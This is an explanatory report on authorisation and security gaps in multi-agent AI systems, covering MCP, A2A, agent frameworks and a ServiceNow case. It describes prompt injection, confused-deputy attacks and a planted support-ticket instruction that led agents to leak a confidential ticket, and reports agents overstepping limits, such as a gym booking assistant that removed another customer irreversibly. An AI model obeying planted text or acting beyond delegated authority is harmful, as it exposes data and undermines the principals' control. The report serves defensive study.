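# Security of multi-agent AI systems that lack central governance and standard policy enforcement

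## What multi-agent systems are and how access is normally controlled

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages, share state or hand each other work. Each agent combines a large language model with ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The model produces a plan, the software carries out an action and returns the outcome to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code and process documents, and the agents need credentials for company systems to do this work. Much of the security of multi-agent systems depends on who may use those credentials, for what purpose, and what happens when one agent acts at the request of another.

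In mid-2026, organisations had many agents but still rarely connected them deliberately, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Coding tools were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents that serve different employees can also interact by accident, through a shared document or calendar.

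On 1 May 2026, six national agencies from five countries released joint guidance (CISA, 2026), titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies urge organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to monitor their agents continuously. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

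### One request through three agents

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an employee who asks an AI assistant to book a meeting, summarise a financial report and email the highlights to three stakeholders. The assistant hands the booking to a calendar agent, the report to a document-analysis agent and the message to an email agent.

The assistant is the orchestrator, the agent that divides the task. The three agents that each receive a part of the task are sub-agents. The employee is the principal, the person on whose authority all the agents act. The path from the employee through the assistant and a sub-agent to the mail server is a delegation chain.

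Each chain ends in a tool call. The software around the email agent gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs. The model writes a structured request that names the mail tool and fills in the recipients, subject and text. The surrounding software reads the request, contacts the mail server with a stored credential, and returns the result to the model. Because the model never contacts the mail server directly, other software can stop the request before it is carried out. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that the decision to allow an action should be made at this point.

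In the office example, it is unclear who allowed the email agent to read the financial report. According to the O'Reilly author, nobody explicitly grants this permission in most current architectures. The logs may show that one service called another, but they don't record a decision to give the second service the report. The claim about "most" architectures is a practitioner's judgement unsupported by a count, and the author is developing a protocol to address this problem.

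### How access control works

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it requests. For example, a document server can verify that a request comes from the email agent but still have no information on whether the employee wanted that agent to open the report. Access control refers to the rules and mechanisms that implement authorisation, such as attaching permissions to job roles.

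People log in as themselves, while programs commonly use service accounts, which belong to a piece of software. If three agents share one service account, their actions look the same in the logs, according to O'Reilly.

The simplest credential for a program is a static API key, a secret string that the program sends with each request. It is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, so the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow" button that lets one application access another, issues narrower tokens with scopes that define the actions and data each token permits. Scopes are still coarse for office tasks. As Surapani and colleagues observe, a scope such as "email.send" does not specify the recipient or purpose, so it allows a message to a competitor as well as one to the three stakeholders.

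OAuth also handles handoffs between agents poorly. It was designed for a person who approves access once and a single application that receives a token. Suppose the assistant passes work to the document agent, which starts its own helper. Each later agent either reuses the original token, which gives it more access than its task requires, or has no token, so nobody can trace its access.

The traditional answer to excess access is least privilege, the rule that each party gets only the access its task needs. The O'Reilly author applies it to a payment. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to settle a bill, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. The bookkeeping agent needs confirmation that an authorised payer made the request, and the banking agent needs confirmation that an authorised bookkeeper passed it on.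 The author says that almost no current tooling gives a sub-agent fewer permissions than its parent by default. However, there are now several proposals for credentials that narrow at each handoff.

A rule of this kind needs an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses an action according to a written policy. For example, when the email agent requests the report, a gateway in front of the document store can check the policy and either deliver the file or refuse the request. A line in the email agent's instructions telling it to leave financial reports alone is not an enforcement point, because the model may fail to follow it. Surapani and colleagues describe the model as proposing a tool call and the system as deciding whether to allow it. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain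 open to challenge afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably do all of this from end to end.

These arrangements assume that credentials are held by either a stable program or an employee. A service account normally belongs to a program that works on known resources, so an administrator can give it a fixed set of permissions and expect it to keep using them in the same way. An employee is less predictable and often has broader access, but can be fired or sued. An agent fits neither description because it selects its steps while it runs, its tools can change without anyone rewriting its code, and it may exist for only a few minutes. Reid and colleagues note that the threat of dismissal or liability, which deters people, has no effect on an agent.

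An agent's actions can go well beyond the user's request, as a small Australian incident shows. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had wanted the classes but had not explicitly approved this way of getting them.

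### Prompt injection

The gym's agent went wrong without an attacker, but attackers can also exploit agents through prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page it reads as text in one input. In a prompt injection, someone places text in that input and the model follows it as an instruction, although no principal gave it.

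Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, says prompt injection arises because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. Defences for language models include filters that look for planted instructions, training methods that give real instructions priority, and ways of marking text as data. In the NCSC's view, all of them try to add a distinction to a system that lacks it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the agency's author as calling prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully mitigate. The agency's practical advice, summarised by Security Boulevard in *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated,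 NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), is to assume that an attacker can override the model's instructions and to limit the damage with controls outside the model.

It is harder than it looks to say which outside instructions count as an attack. A recipe website that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F is giving it an instruction, and the user wants the agent to follow it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore require two things for what they call indirect prompt injection: the instruction comes from a source that has not authenticated itself, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An email that tells a summarising agent to send all customer data to a stranger meets both conditions. (Their "direct" prompt injection covers a logged-in user who tells an agent to ignore its operator's rules, for example to reveal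 a confidential pricing method.)

One of Siu and colleagues' own examples does not fit their definition well. The recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the agent pays for the groceries with that card. The action passes the two-part test because paying for groceries serves the task. Yet elsewhere in the paper they treat it as a security violation, reasoning sensibly that only the user should choose the card. The test also requires knowing which text caused the model to act. Siu and colleagues call the functions that would determine this "oracles" and do not claim that perfect ones exist. This is a good reason to rely on limits that apply regardless of what the model has read.

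### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone induces to use it on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. The idea is older than language models, and Siu and colleagues give it a compact form. They draw a graph of permissions in which *R* is a set of ordered pairs. The pair (*a*, *b*) belongs to *R* if *a* may access *b*. An agent that accesses a resource at a logged-in user's request is a confused deputy when

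(user, resource) ∉ *R*  and  (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In words: the user has no access to the resource, and the agent has.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The employee has no permission to open the human resources database, so the pair (employee, HR database) is not in *R*. The agent does administrative work and has permission, so (agent, HR database) is in *R*. The agent sends the query under its own account. The database authenticates the agent, finds a valid permission and returns the salaries, which the agent displays to the employee. Every login was genuine and the database applied its rule properly, but it checked the agent's permissions instead of the employee's. If the agent had acted with the employee's permissions, the database would have refused the query.

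Taken literally, the condition also covers some harmless services. Many office systems exist to give people specific answers, such as how many leave days they have left, from a database they aren't allowed to open. The definition works only if a "resource" can be as small as one person's record, and setting permissions at that level for every agent takes a lot of work.

An agent can also take the employee's role. Reid and colleagues describe an agent without permission sending a request to an agent with permission, which carries it out as though someone in charge had approved it. Models generally do not learn in training to question the authority behind a prompt. In the office example, the email agent might have no access to the finance folder but still get the report by asking the document-analysis agent for it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorisation again at every privileged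 action, so that a message from another agent never counts as proof of permission.

Prompt injection fits the same pattern, except that an outsider's text replaces the employee's request. The NCSC therefore suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

### Who sets the rules

The agents described so far could all belong to one employer. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues published a framework they wrote at the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the least amount of common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

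Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules on them. For example, a company may use IT help-desk agents such as Moveworks to sort and route employees' tickets and reset passwords. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared framework and each governs its own agents within it. This already happens in open-source software, where contributors' coding agents work on the same code under the project's licence and its maintainers' review. Open environments have no central authority. For example, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, can check a traveller in for a flight without a pre-existing list of acceptable counterparties.

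Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation's own deployment decisions determine its tier. They also warn that a customer may connect an agent to a service agent that a company built for human customers. This fits awkwardly with their first claim, because the system then includes an independently governed agent, and the company has left singular governance without deciding to.

Four governance practices come under strain as agents interact, in Reid and colleagues' analysis:

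- Attribution means assigning responsibility for an outcome. Records of a handoff may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to pick out. Sometimes no decisive step exists, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.
- Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. With delegation, it has to cover every agent that another agent starts, including what happens to those agents if someone shuts the first one down.
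- Oversight means that responsible people can follow what agents do and intervene. Agents can produce requests for approval faster than anyone can read them, and tired reviewers start to approve by reflex.
- Evaluation means establishing that a system is fit for its purpose. Agents that pass their tests one at a time may still fail in combination. Cemri and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, found that miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three failures of the multi-agent systems they studied.

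These difficulties arise when a system lacks a common authority to set rules, a common mechanism to enforce them, or both.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with an invented example. A company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The company had the authority to set the limit and had set it correctly, but nothing checked the purchase against it when the agent committed to the deal. The office request has the same defect, since the employer could forbid the email agent to read financial reports but has no working check between the agents.

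An open environment can have the opposite problem, with enforcement but no central governance. An airline may protect its own booking system with an excellent gateway, but no body has the authority to issue or revoke identities for all the agents that connect to it. An agent that the airline has banned can therefore return under a new identifier. When work crosses from one organisation to another, both gaps may be present, because each organisation keeps its own logs, identities and monitoring, and by default these are not connected.

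## Agent frameworks and the Model Context Protocol: what they enforce by default

Many companies build their agents on a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and passes the model's tool requests to the code that carries them out. Their agents start with whatever checks the framework includes. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of them checks by default whether an agent is authorized to make a tool call. It also found that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, provides partial protection.

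Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps. But they state which version of each framework they examined and how, and the frameworks are public, so other researchers can check the findings.

### A standard for hijacked agents

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. They consider a system well governed only if a hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential outside the program that received it, and leaves a record of who authorised its actions. The standard is strict, but it matches the NCSC's advice to assume that an attacker can override a model's instructions.

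They consider four threats, which the office assistant from the previous section can illustrate:

- **Confused deputy:** A planted instruction in the financial report leads the email agent to send the highlights to a competitor. The agent has permission to send email, but the employee never intended this message.
- **Token theft and replay:** An attacker copies a bearer token from a log and uses it on another computer.
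- **Privilege escalation through prompt injection:** Planted text leads an agent to request a broader scope or call a tool that its task does not require.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** An attacker takes over the calendar agent. If that agent holds the assistant's full credentials, the attacker can also open the finance folder and the mailbox.

From these threats, Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements. The table shows which of them each product meets by default, in their assessment.

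| Requirement | Meaning | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation provenance | Cryptographic evidence links every agent's authority to a human's grant | Absent | Partial |
| Attenuation | A handoff can narrow the scope but never widen it | Absent | Absent |
| Sender-constrained credentials | A credential works only for the program that received it from the issuer | Absent | Partial |
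| Short lifetime | Credentials expire soon after issue | Absent | Provided |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Absent | Partial |
| Revocation | A withdrawal of authority quickly reaches every enforcement point | Absent | Partial |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its delegation chain | Absent | Absent |
| Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure decides on access, never the model | Absent | Partial |

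The paper's MCP ratings are inconsistent. In a separate comparison of MCP with other standards, Dantuluri and Sundi rate rotation and revocation as absent and audit as partial, without explaining the difference.

They regard enforcement outside the model as the most important requirement, because a hijacked model that controls access will grant it. Meeting all eight requirements would still leave some of the confused-deputy threat. For example, an email agent that may write only to the three stakeholders can still send them false figures, because its permissions allow the message.

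### How they examined the frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi first wrote a small agent program to represent common practice. It gives the main agent one broad bearer token, passes the same token to sub-agents and tools, and lets the model decide whether an action is acceptable. All four attacks inevitably succeeded because the program has none of the eight protections. The result illustrates the danger of the practice but does not measure how common it is.

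The LangGraph test is better evidence because it used the real framework, version 1.2.10. LangGraph represents a workflow as a graph. In the test, one node requested tool calls, as an agent would, and another node executed them. Dantuluri and Sundi replaced the model with a script that produced a hijacked agent's requests, and the tool node executed calls outside the agent's task. This shows that LangGraph's default settings do not stop such calls once an agent has been hijacked. The test does not measure how easily an attacker could hijack a model, because no model took part.

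Dantuluri and Sundi inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5 but did not run the attacks. For MCP, they read the specification. They rate a product "vulnerable" to a threat if its defaults do not prevent that threat, a standard that makes the rating easy to receive. For example, a framework with no credential system of its own is automatically rated vulnerable to token theft, although the stolen token would come from some other system.

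Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none has a fixed check that examines the details of each call and blocks it unless a rule allows it. For example, a developer can withhold the email tool, but an agent that has it can by default email anyone. Both audits cover LangGraph, and they agree about it.

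### What framework makers leave to developers

Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the makers of the three frameworks do not claim to offer an authorisation system and leave confinement to the developer.

There is a good case for this division of work, because a framework's makers cannot know which of a company's employees may read which folders, while the company already keeps this information in its access systems. A developer can add a check to each tool's code, put a gateway in front of the tools, or connect an external policy engine. An agent that only summarises public web pages may not need any of these.

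Nothing prompts developers to add authorisation checks, because a missing check causes no error and the agent works just as well in a demonstration without it. Companies that do add checks each write their own, so an agent from one company has no standard way to learn or follow another's rules. MCP addresses part of this problem by giving agents and tools from different makers a common procedure for access.

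### How an agent gets a token under MCP

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches a company's files. An MCP client is the part of an agent's software that connects to the server. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, sets out the current access rules. It applies OAuth to agents and tools, but authorisation remains optional. Developers who support it should follow the OAuth procedure for servers reached over the web. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client should instead get their credentials from the computer's environment.

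Suppose the document-analysis agent needs a report from an MCP server in front of the company's file store. The procedure is as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself. It should also name the scope that the request needs, such as "files:read".
2. The client downloads the document, which identifies the authorisation server. This is the system that issues tokens for the file store, and it may belong to the same organisation or a different one.
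3. The client downloads the authorisation server's details and obtains a client ID. The preferred ID is a web address where the authorisation server can read a description of the client.
4. The client creates a one-time secret, records which authorisation server it expects to answer, and opens the user's browser. Its request includes a "resource" parameter with the address of the MCP server.
5. The user approves the access, and the authorisation server sends a temporary code back through the browser.
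6. The client checks the sender's identity if the response includes it. It then exchanges the code for an access token, using the one-time secret and the same resource parameter.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must confirm that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.

The resource parameter ties a token to one server. If the document agent presents its file-store token to the mail server, the mail server must reject it, which limits the damage when a token leaks. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the parameter binds tokens in this way only when the authorisation server supports it. Clients must send it in either case.

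A token that works only at the file store is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it there until it expires. For this reason, Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP's protection against token theft as partial. They are more generous about short token lifetimes, which they rate as fully provided, although under the specification authorisation servers only "should" issue short-lived tokens. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation.

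Actual servers often fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, over 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. Some of these may be public services that need no login, so not all of them are necessarily vulnerable. More worryingly, the researchers found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 OAuth-enabled servers they tested. The study predates the July revision, but many of the basic OAuth rules were already in place.

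### How permissions grow

An MCP client that follows the rules can still get more access than its task requires. When a server does not name the scope for a request, the client should ask for every scope the server lists. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, this is because a general-purpose client usually lacks the specialist knowledge to choose. The authorisation server and the user are supposed to narrow the selection on the consent screen.

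This relies heavily on the consent screen. According to the same guidance, users may abandon a consent dialogue with too many scopes, and if they accept it, an attacker who finds the token in a log can immediately reach unrelated data and tools. Developers can reduce the risk by starting with a small set of harmless permissions and requesting more only when the agent needs them.

With that approach, an agent's permissions tend to accumulate over a long task, even if each addition was reasonable at the time. Suppose the document agent has permission to read files and later tries to save one. The server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope, "files:write". The client then asks for a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the new one, so that it keeps access it may need again. Attenuation would instead require the agent to pass on narrower permissions when it delegates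 part of its work.

Long tasks also extend how long a permission lasts. A client can request a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without another approval from the user. This is convenient for an agent that works overnight, but it also means the client may keep its access after a short-lived access token expires.

### Why passing a token onward is dangerous

An MCP server often needs another service to complete a request. The file-store server, for example, might fetch a report from an outside cloud provider. Forwarding the token it received from the client would be easiest, but the Model Context Protocol specification prohibits this practice, called token passthrough. The server must obtain a separate token from the cloud provider's own authorisation server.

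The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance gives several reasons not to use one token across services. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can use the token at the others. A client that can use its token directly at a cloud provider can also bypass the MCP server's limits on the number or type of requests. The provider's logs may also attribute a request to the wrong party, which makes incidents harder to investigate.

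Separate tokens do not prevent every confused-deputy attack. The guidance describes one against an MCP server that acts as a go-between, or proxy, for an outside service:

1. The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service, whichever client sent the request.
2. An employee approves the proxy's access once. The outside service stores a cookie in the employee's browser to remember the approval.
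3. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the employee a link.
4. The employee clicks the link. The outside service recognises the client ID and the cookie, and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends its authorisation code to the attacker's web address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now act as the employee.

The outside service cannot distinguish the attacker's client from a legitimate one, because both use the proxy's ID. To prevent the attack, the proxy must show its own consent screen for each new client before it contacts the outside service.

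### What MCP leaves open between agents

MCP's rules cover a client and a server. When the server obtains its own token for the cloud provider, the core rules do not require that token to carry narrower permissions than the client's, or to identify the employee who made the request. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore find that MCP does not narrow permissions from one agent to the next or record delegation across a chain of agents. Developers can adopt optional extensions to the authorisation rules, but one company cannot assume that another has adopted the same ones.

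The gap is wider when agents run in the same program, because a sub-agent can use the assistant's existing connection and token without any MCP request between the two. The sub-agent's requests then look the same to the server as the assistant's.

Tabata (2026) takes a more favourable view in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation. He argues that MCP does not need a fundamentally new approach to access. The July revision made six changes, all based on ideas that OAuth users have known for years. One requires clients to check who sent an authorisation response when the response identifies the sender. He thinks organisations should apply their established practices consistently to agents, clients and servers.

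Dantuluri and Sundi agree that the individual techniques are mature. They compared nine standards, including OAuth and MCP, and concluded that none meets all eight requirements. They also found no standard that combines the techniques for handoffs between agents, and built a credential broker to show that they can be combined. Tabata is persuasive about the connection between a client and a server, which the July changes addressed. A company with several agents in a chain needs more, because each connection can follow the rules while nobody checks whether the last action matches the original request.

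### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. MCP connects an agent to a tool, whereas A2A lets one agent give a task to another without either having to reveal its internal memory, plans or tools.

An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, web address and login requirements. Another agent, the client, reads the card, logs in and sends a message. The receiving agent can answer immediately or create a task with its own ID. The client can then check the task's progress or ask to cancel it, but cancellation may fail, for example because the task has already finished.

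According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation. The receiving agent must verify access before it runs any query that could reveal whether a task exists. An agent from another company therefore should not be able to list or cancel the office assistant's tasks.

The rules about what an agent may do while it works on a task are looser. In an older version of the A2A documentation, the receiving agent must authenticate every request, but the protocol does not cover part of the process before the client sends its credentials. According to another older A2A page, the receiving agent must enforce appropriate authorisation before it uses a database or other tool for a sensitive action. It should base its decision on the authenticated identity, which can be a user, an application or both.

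In the office example, the assistant might log in to the document-analysis agent as an application, without the employee's identity. The document agent then cannot check whether the employee is allowed to read the financial report, and it can become a confused deputy even though both agents followed the login procedure.

MCP specifies how a client obtains a token and which server may accept it in more detail than A2A, which covers tasks more fully and relies on ordinary web security for the rest. Neither protocol has a standard rule that narrows a user's authority each time one agent hands work to another.

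### Why companies postpone controls

Companies can add the missing controls, but they often put off the work. One shortcut is to let an agent use an employee's credentials. Michael Scott, Immuta's security chief, says in the Help Net Security interview *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents commonly have excessive permissions, especially in this case. The agent can then reach services that the employee didn't intend it to use for the task.

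Scott argues that an agent should have less access than its user, because it may combine information or find routes that a person would overlook. The right limits are hard to set in advance, because one agent may work for several employees with different permissions and may start another agent that nobody planned for. At Immuta, staff must submit an agent for review before they publish it, and new connections also need approval. These reviews take time, and Scott expects many companies to deploy risky agents without adequate safeguards because they are rushing to cut costs and get ahead of competitors.

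Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, describes a similar delay in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Defining what a new agent should be allowed to do is difficult, and nobody wants to interrupt a useful workflow. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the most important data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and blocking everything else.

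The same article reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Help Net Security does not name the survey's sponsor, and Nandakumara is the only person it quotes. Of the respondents, 70% said their organisation now lets AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three in four organisations had experienced an AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without approval, and similar shares reported that an agent had accessed forbidden data or taken an unapproved action.

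When asked about monitoring, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The 84% figure is therefore weak evidence that a company could reconstruct an incident afterward.

Respondents also had to name their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself were among the most common, along with outside containment and human oversight. Because respondents could choose only two answers, the other three-quarters may also have explicit permissions. Still, the results suggest that many organisations rely on the model to follow its instructions, an assumption that Dantuluri and Sundi reject.

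Another survey, which Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence Security, a seller of protection for AI agents, found a similar gap between confidence and practice. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% of the 202 IT and security leaders surveyed were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The others relied on broad standing permissions, which some rarely or never reviewed. Of all respondents, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope.

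Companies that sell identity products have published comparable results. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* bases the finding in its title on 228 survey responses. Aembit, an identity company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they had authority to do.

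The sponsors of these three surveys all benefit if companies worry about agents, and the figures are respondents' own estimates, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, all three surveys found that many organisations have not set or checked their agents' permissions, and respondents have little reason to exaggerate their own failings.

### What developers disclose

A company that buys a finished agent product has to rely partly on what the developer discloses. The MIT AI Agent Index, a public catalogue, records this information for individual products. Its entry *AI Agents* covers a product of that name from ServiceNow. Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage IT, human resources and customer service.

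According to the entry, customers can limit who may find or start an agent and which data it can use while running. They can monitor several agents through a panel of decision logs. The product supports both MCP and A2A.

The researchers found much less about safety. They recorded "None found" for agent isolation methods, the types of risk ServiceNow had evaluated, internal safety test results and testing by outside parties. They also could not tell which protections operate in the background. ServiceNow may have done this work without publishing it, but customers cannot consider unpublished tests when deciding how much access to give an agent.

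Outside systems also have trouble recognising these agents, because all ServiceNow systems use the same technical label when they contact a website, whether or not the request comes from an AI agent. Under known incidents, the index lists research by the security company AppOmni into prompt injection and how ServiceNow's agents discover one another.

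## ServiceNow: a low-privilege agent that recruits a more powerful one

In research AppOmni published in November 2025, Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, found that someone with very little access to a company's ServiceNow system could leave text for a weak agent to read, and that the weak agent would then recruit a stronger one to act on it. AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

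The agents belong to Now Assist, ServiceNow's generative AI product. Companies store support tickets, user accounts and other information as records in ServiceNow, and the agents read and change these records for employees. Everything in this case happened inside one company's instance, which is its own copy of the platform, so the company had the authority to set rules for every agent involved. The weakness was in the default settings.

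### How Now Assist agents find one another

Developers can connect ServiceNow's Now Assist agents by placing them in a single workflow, but a feature called agent discovery also lets the agents cooperate without one. When an agent cannot finish a task alone, a background component called the AiA ReAct Engine uses a second component, the Orchestrator, to find the most suitable agent, and then hands the work to that agent. According to AppOmni, most users and even platform administrators do not realise that these components exist.

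One agent can recruit another under three conditions, and ServiceNow's defaults met all of them:

- The language model supports agent discovery. Both models that customers could choose at the time, ServiceNow's own Now LLM and Azure OpenAI, supported it.
- The agents belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents into a team when a company deployed them to the same chat assistant.
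- The recruited agent is "discoverable". ServiceNow switched this setting on when a company published an agent.

The name of the last setting gave administrators little warning that other agents could start a discoverable agent. ServiceNow's explanation gave them no reason to expect it either. In May 2025, *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* explained that a discoverable agent starts when its purpose matches something a user says.

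### A support ticket that put two agents to work

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat assistant that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets and summarised them so that staff could categorise them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and related records.

He then created a low-privilege account that could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. He used it to file a ticket with instructions hidden in the description. The instructions told any agent that read the ticket to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into it, with help from other agents if necessary. AppOmni calls the technique second-order prompt injection, because the planted text stays in a record until another person's agent reads it.

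The attack worked when the administrator asked for help with the new ticket. The table shows whose permissions applied at each step.

| Step | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|
| The low-privilege user files a ticket that contains the planted text | The low-privilege user's |
| The administrator asks the categorising agent to process the ticket | The administrator's |
| The categorising agent reads the ticket and follows the planted text | The administrator's |
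| The Orchestrator finds the Record Management agent | Team membership and the discoverable setting determined which agents it could find |
| The agents read the confidential ticket and copy its contents into the new one | The administrator's |
| The low-privilege user opens their own ticket and reads the confidential text | The low-privilege user's |

Each access check was correct in isolation. The administrator could read and change both tickets, and the low-privilege user could read their own. But none of the checks accounted for the low-privilege user having chosen what to copy.

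Unlike the agent in the salary example, the ServiceNow agents acted with the permissions of the user who started them, which is the platform's default. The attack still succeeded because that user was an administrator. The attack is in substance a confused deputy problem, but Siu and colleagues' formula would not classify it as one because the user had access to the confidential ticket.

The damage depends on what the team's agents can do. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and he emailed out the contents of records.

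ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, but that did not necessarily mean it would stop an attack. According to ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, dated July 2025, the feature detected and logged attempts, and customers could also configure it to block the response. By March 2026, ServiceNow had made blocking the default and enabled detection for most Now Assist skills, but customers still had to configure the protection for skills they built themselves.

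### ServiceNow's reply and AppOmni's advice

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. It updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly, as CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports.

AppOmni advised customers to change how they set up their agents:

- Tools that change records or send email should run in supervised mode, where a user approves each action first.
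- Administrators should leave off a system property that makes tools run without approval even when someone has marked them as supervised. It is off by default.
- Each team should contain only the agents that a particular task needs. A ticket-reading agent then cannot find one that edits records.
- Security staff should compare the tools an agent used with the request it started from. AppOmni's own product automates this comparison.

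Small teams of agents are the most dependable of these measures because they work even when nobody notices the planted text, but they sacrifice some of the convenience of agent discovery. Supervised mode keeps that convenience but depends on an administrator who is alert enough to question why a request to categorise one ticket now involves copying text from another.

### Is an unsafe default a vulnerability?

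ServiceNow has a reasonable case that the behaviour is not a bug. The platform followed its own access rules, customers could change every setting involved, and agents need to find each other to work together. Costello likewise told The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". The attack also works only when the relevant tools run without human approval. In a later test by AppOmni, the Record Management agent's tool for creating records was in supervised mode, so the default discovery settings may not have been enough for the attack unless a customer had also let some tools run unsupervised.

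A customer would see the matter differently, because a low-privilege user read a confidential ticket that the company's rules barred that user from reading. Costello argued that these settings are easy to overlook. An administrator who does not know that the Orchestrator exists cannot decide whether to accept the risk, so in practice ServiceNow decided for them when it chose the default.

When a vendor accepts that a problem is a vulnerability, it normally issues a fix and a public notice with a severity score. If it calls the problem a configuration issue instead, each customer has to read the documentation and change its own settings, and many will not. An unsafe default that the vendor can predict and the customer cannot easily see therefore deserves the same urgency as a vulnerability, even if no code is faulty.

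ServiceNow has since tightened some of its access controls, without attributing the changes to AppOmni's research. Access control lists (ACLs) determine which users may start an agent. ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, dated May 2026, acknowledges that five new types of ACL "default to allow access, expanding the platform attack surface". New instances now refuse access to any agent that has no explicit rule. Older instances keep the permissive default after an upgrade unless an administrator opts in, according to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*.

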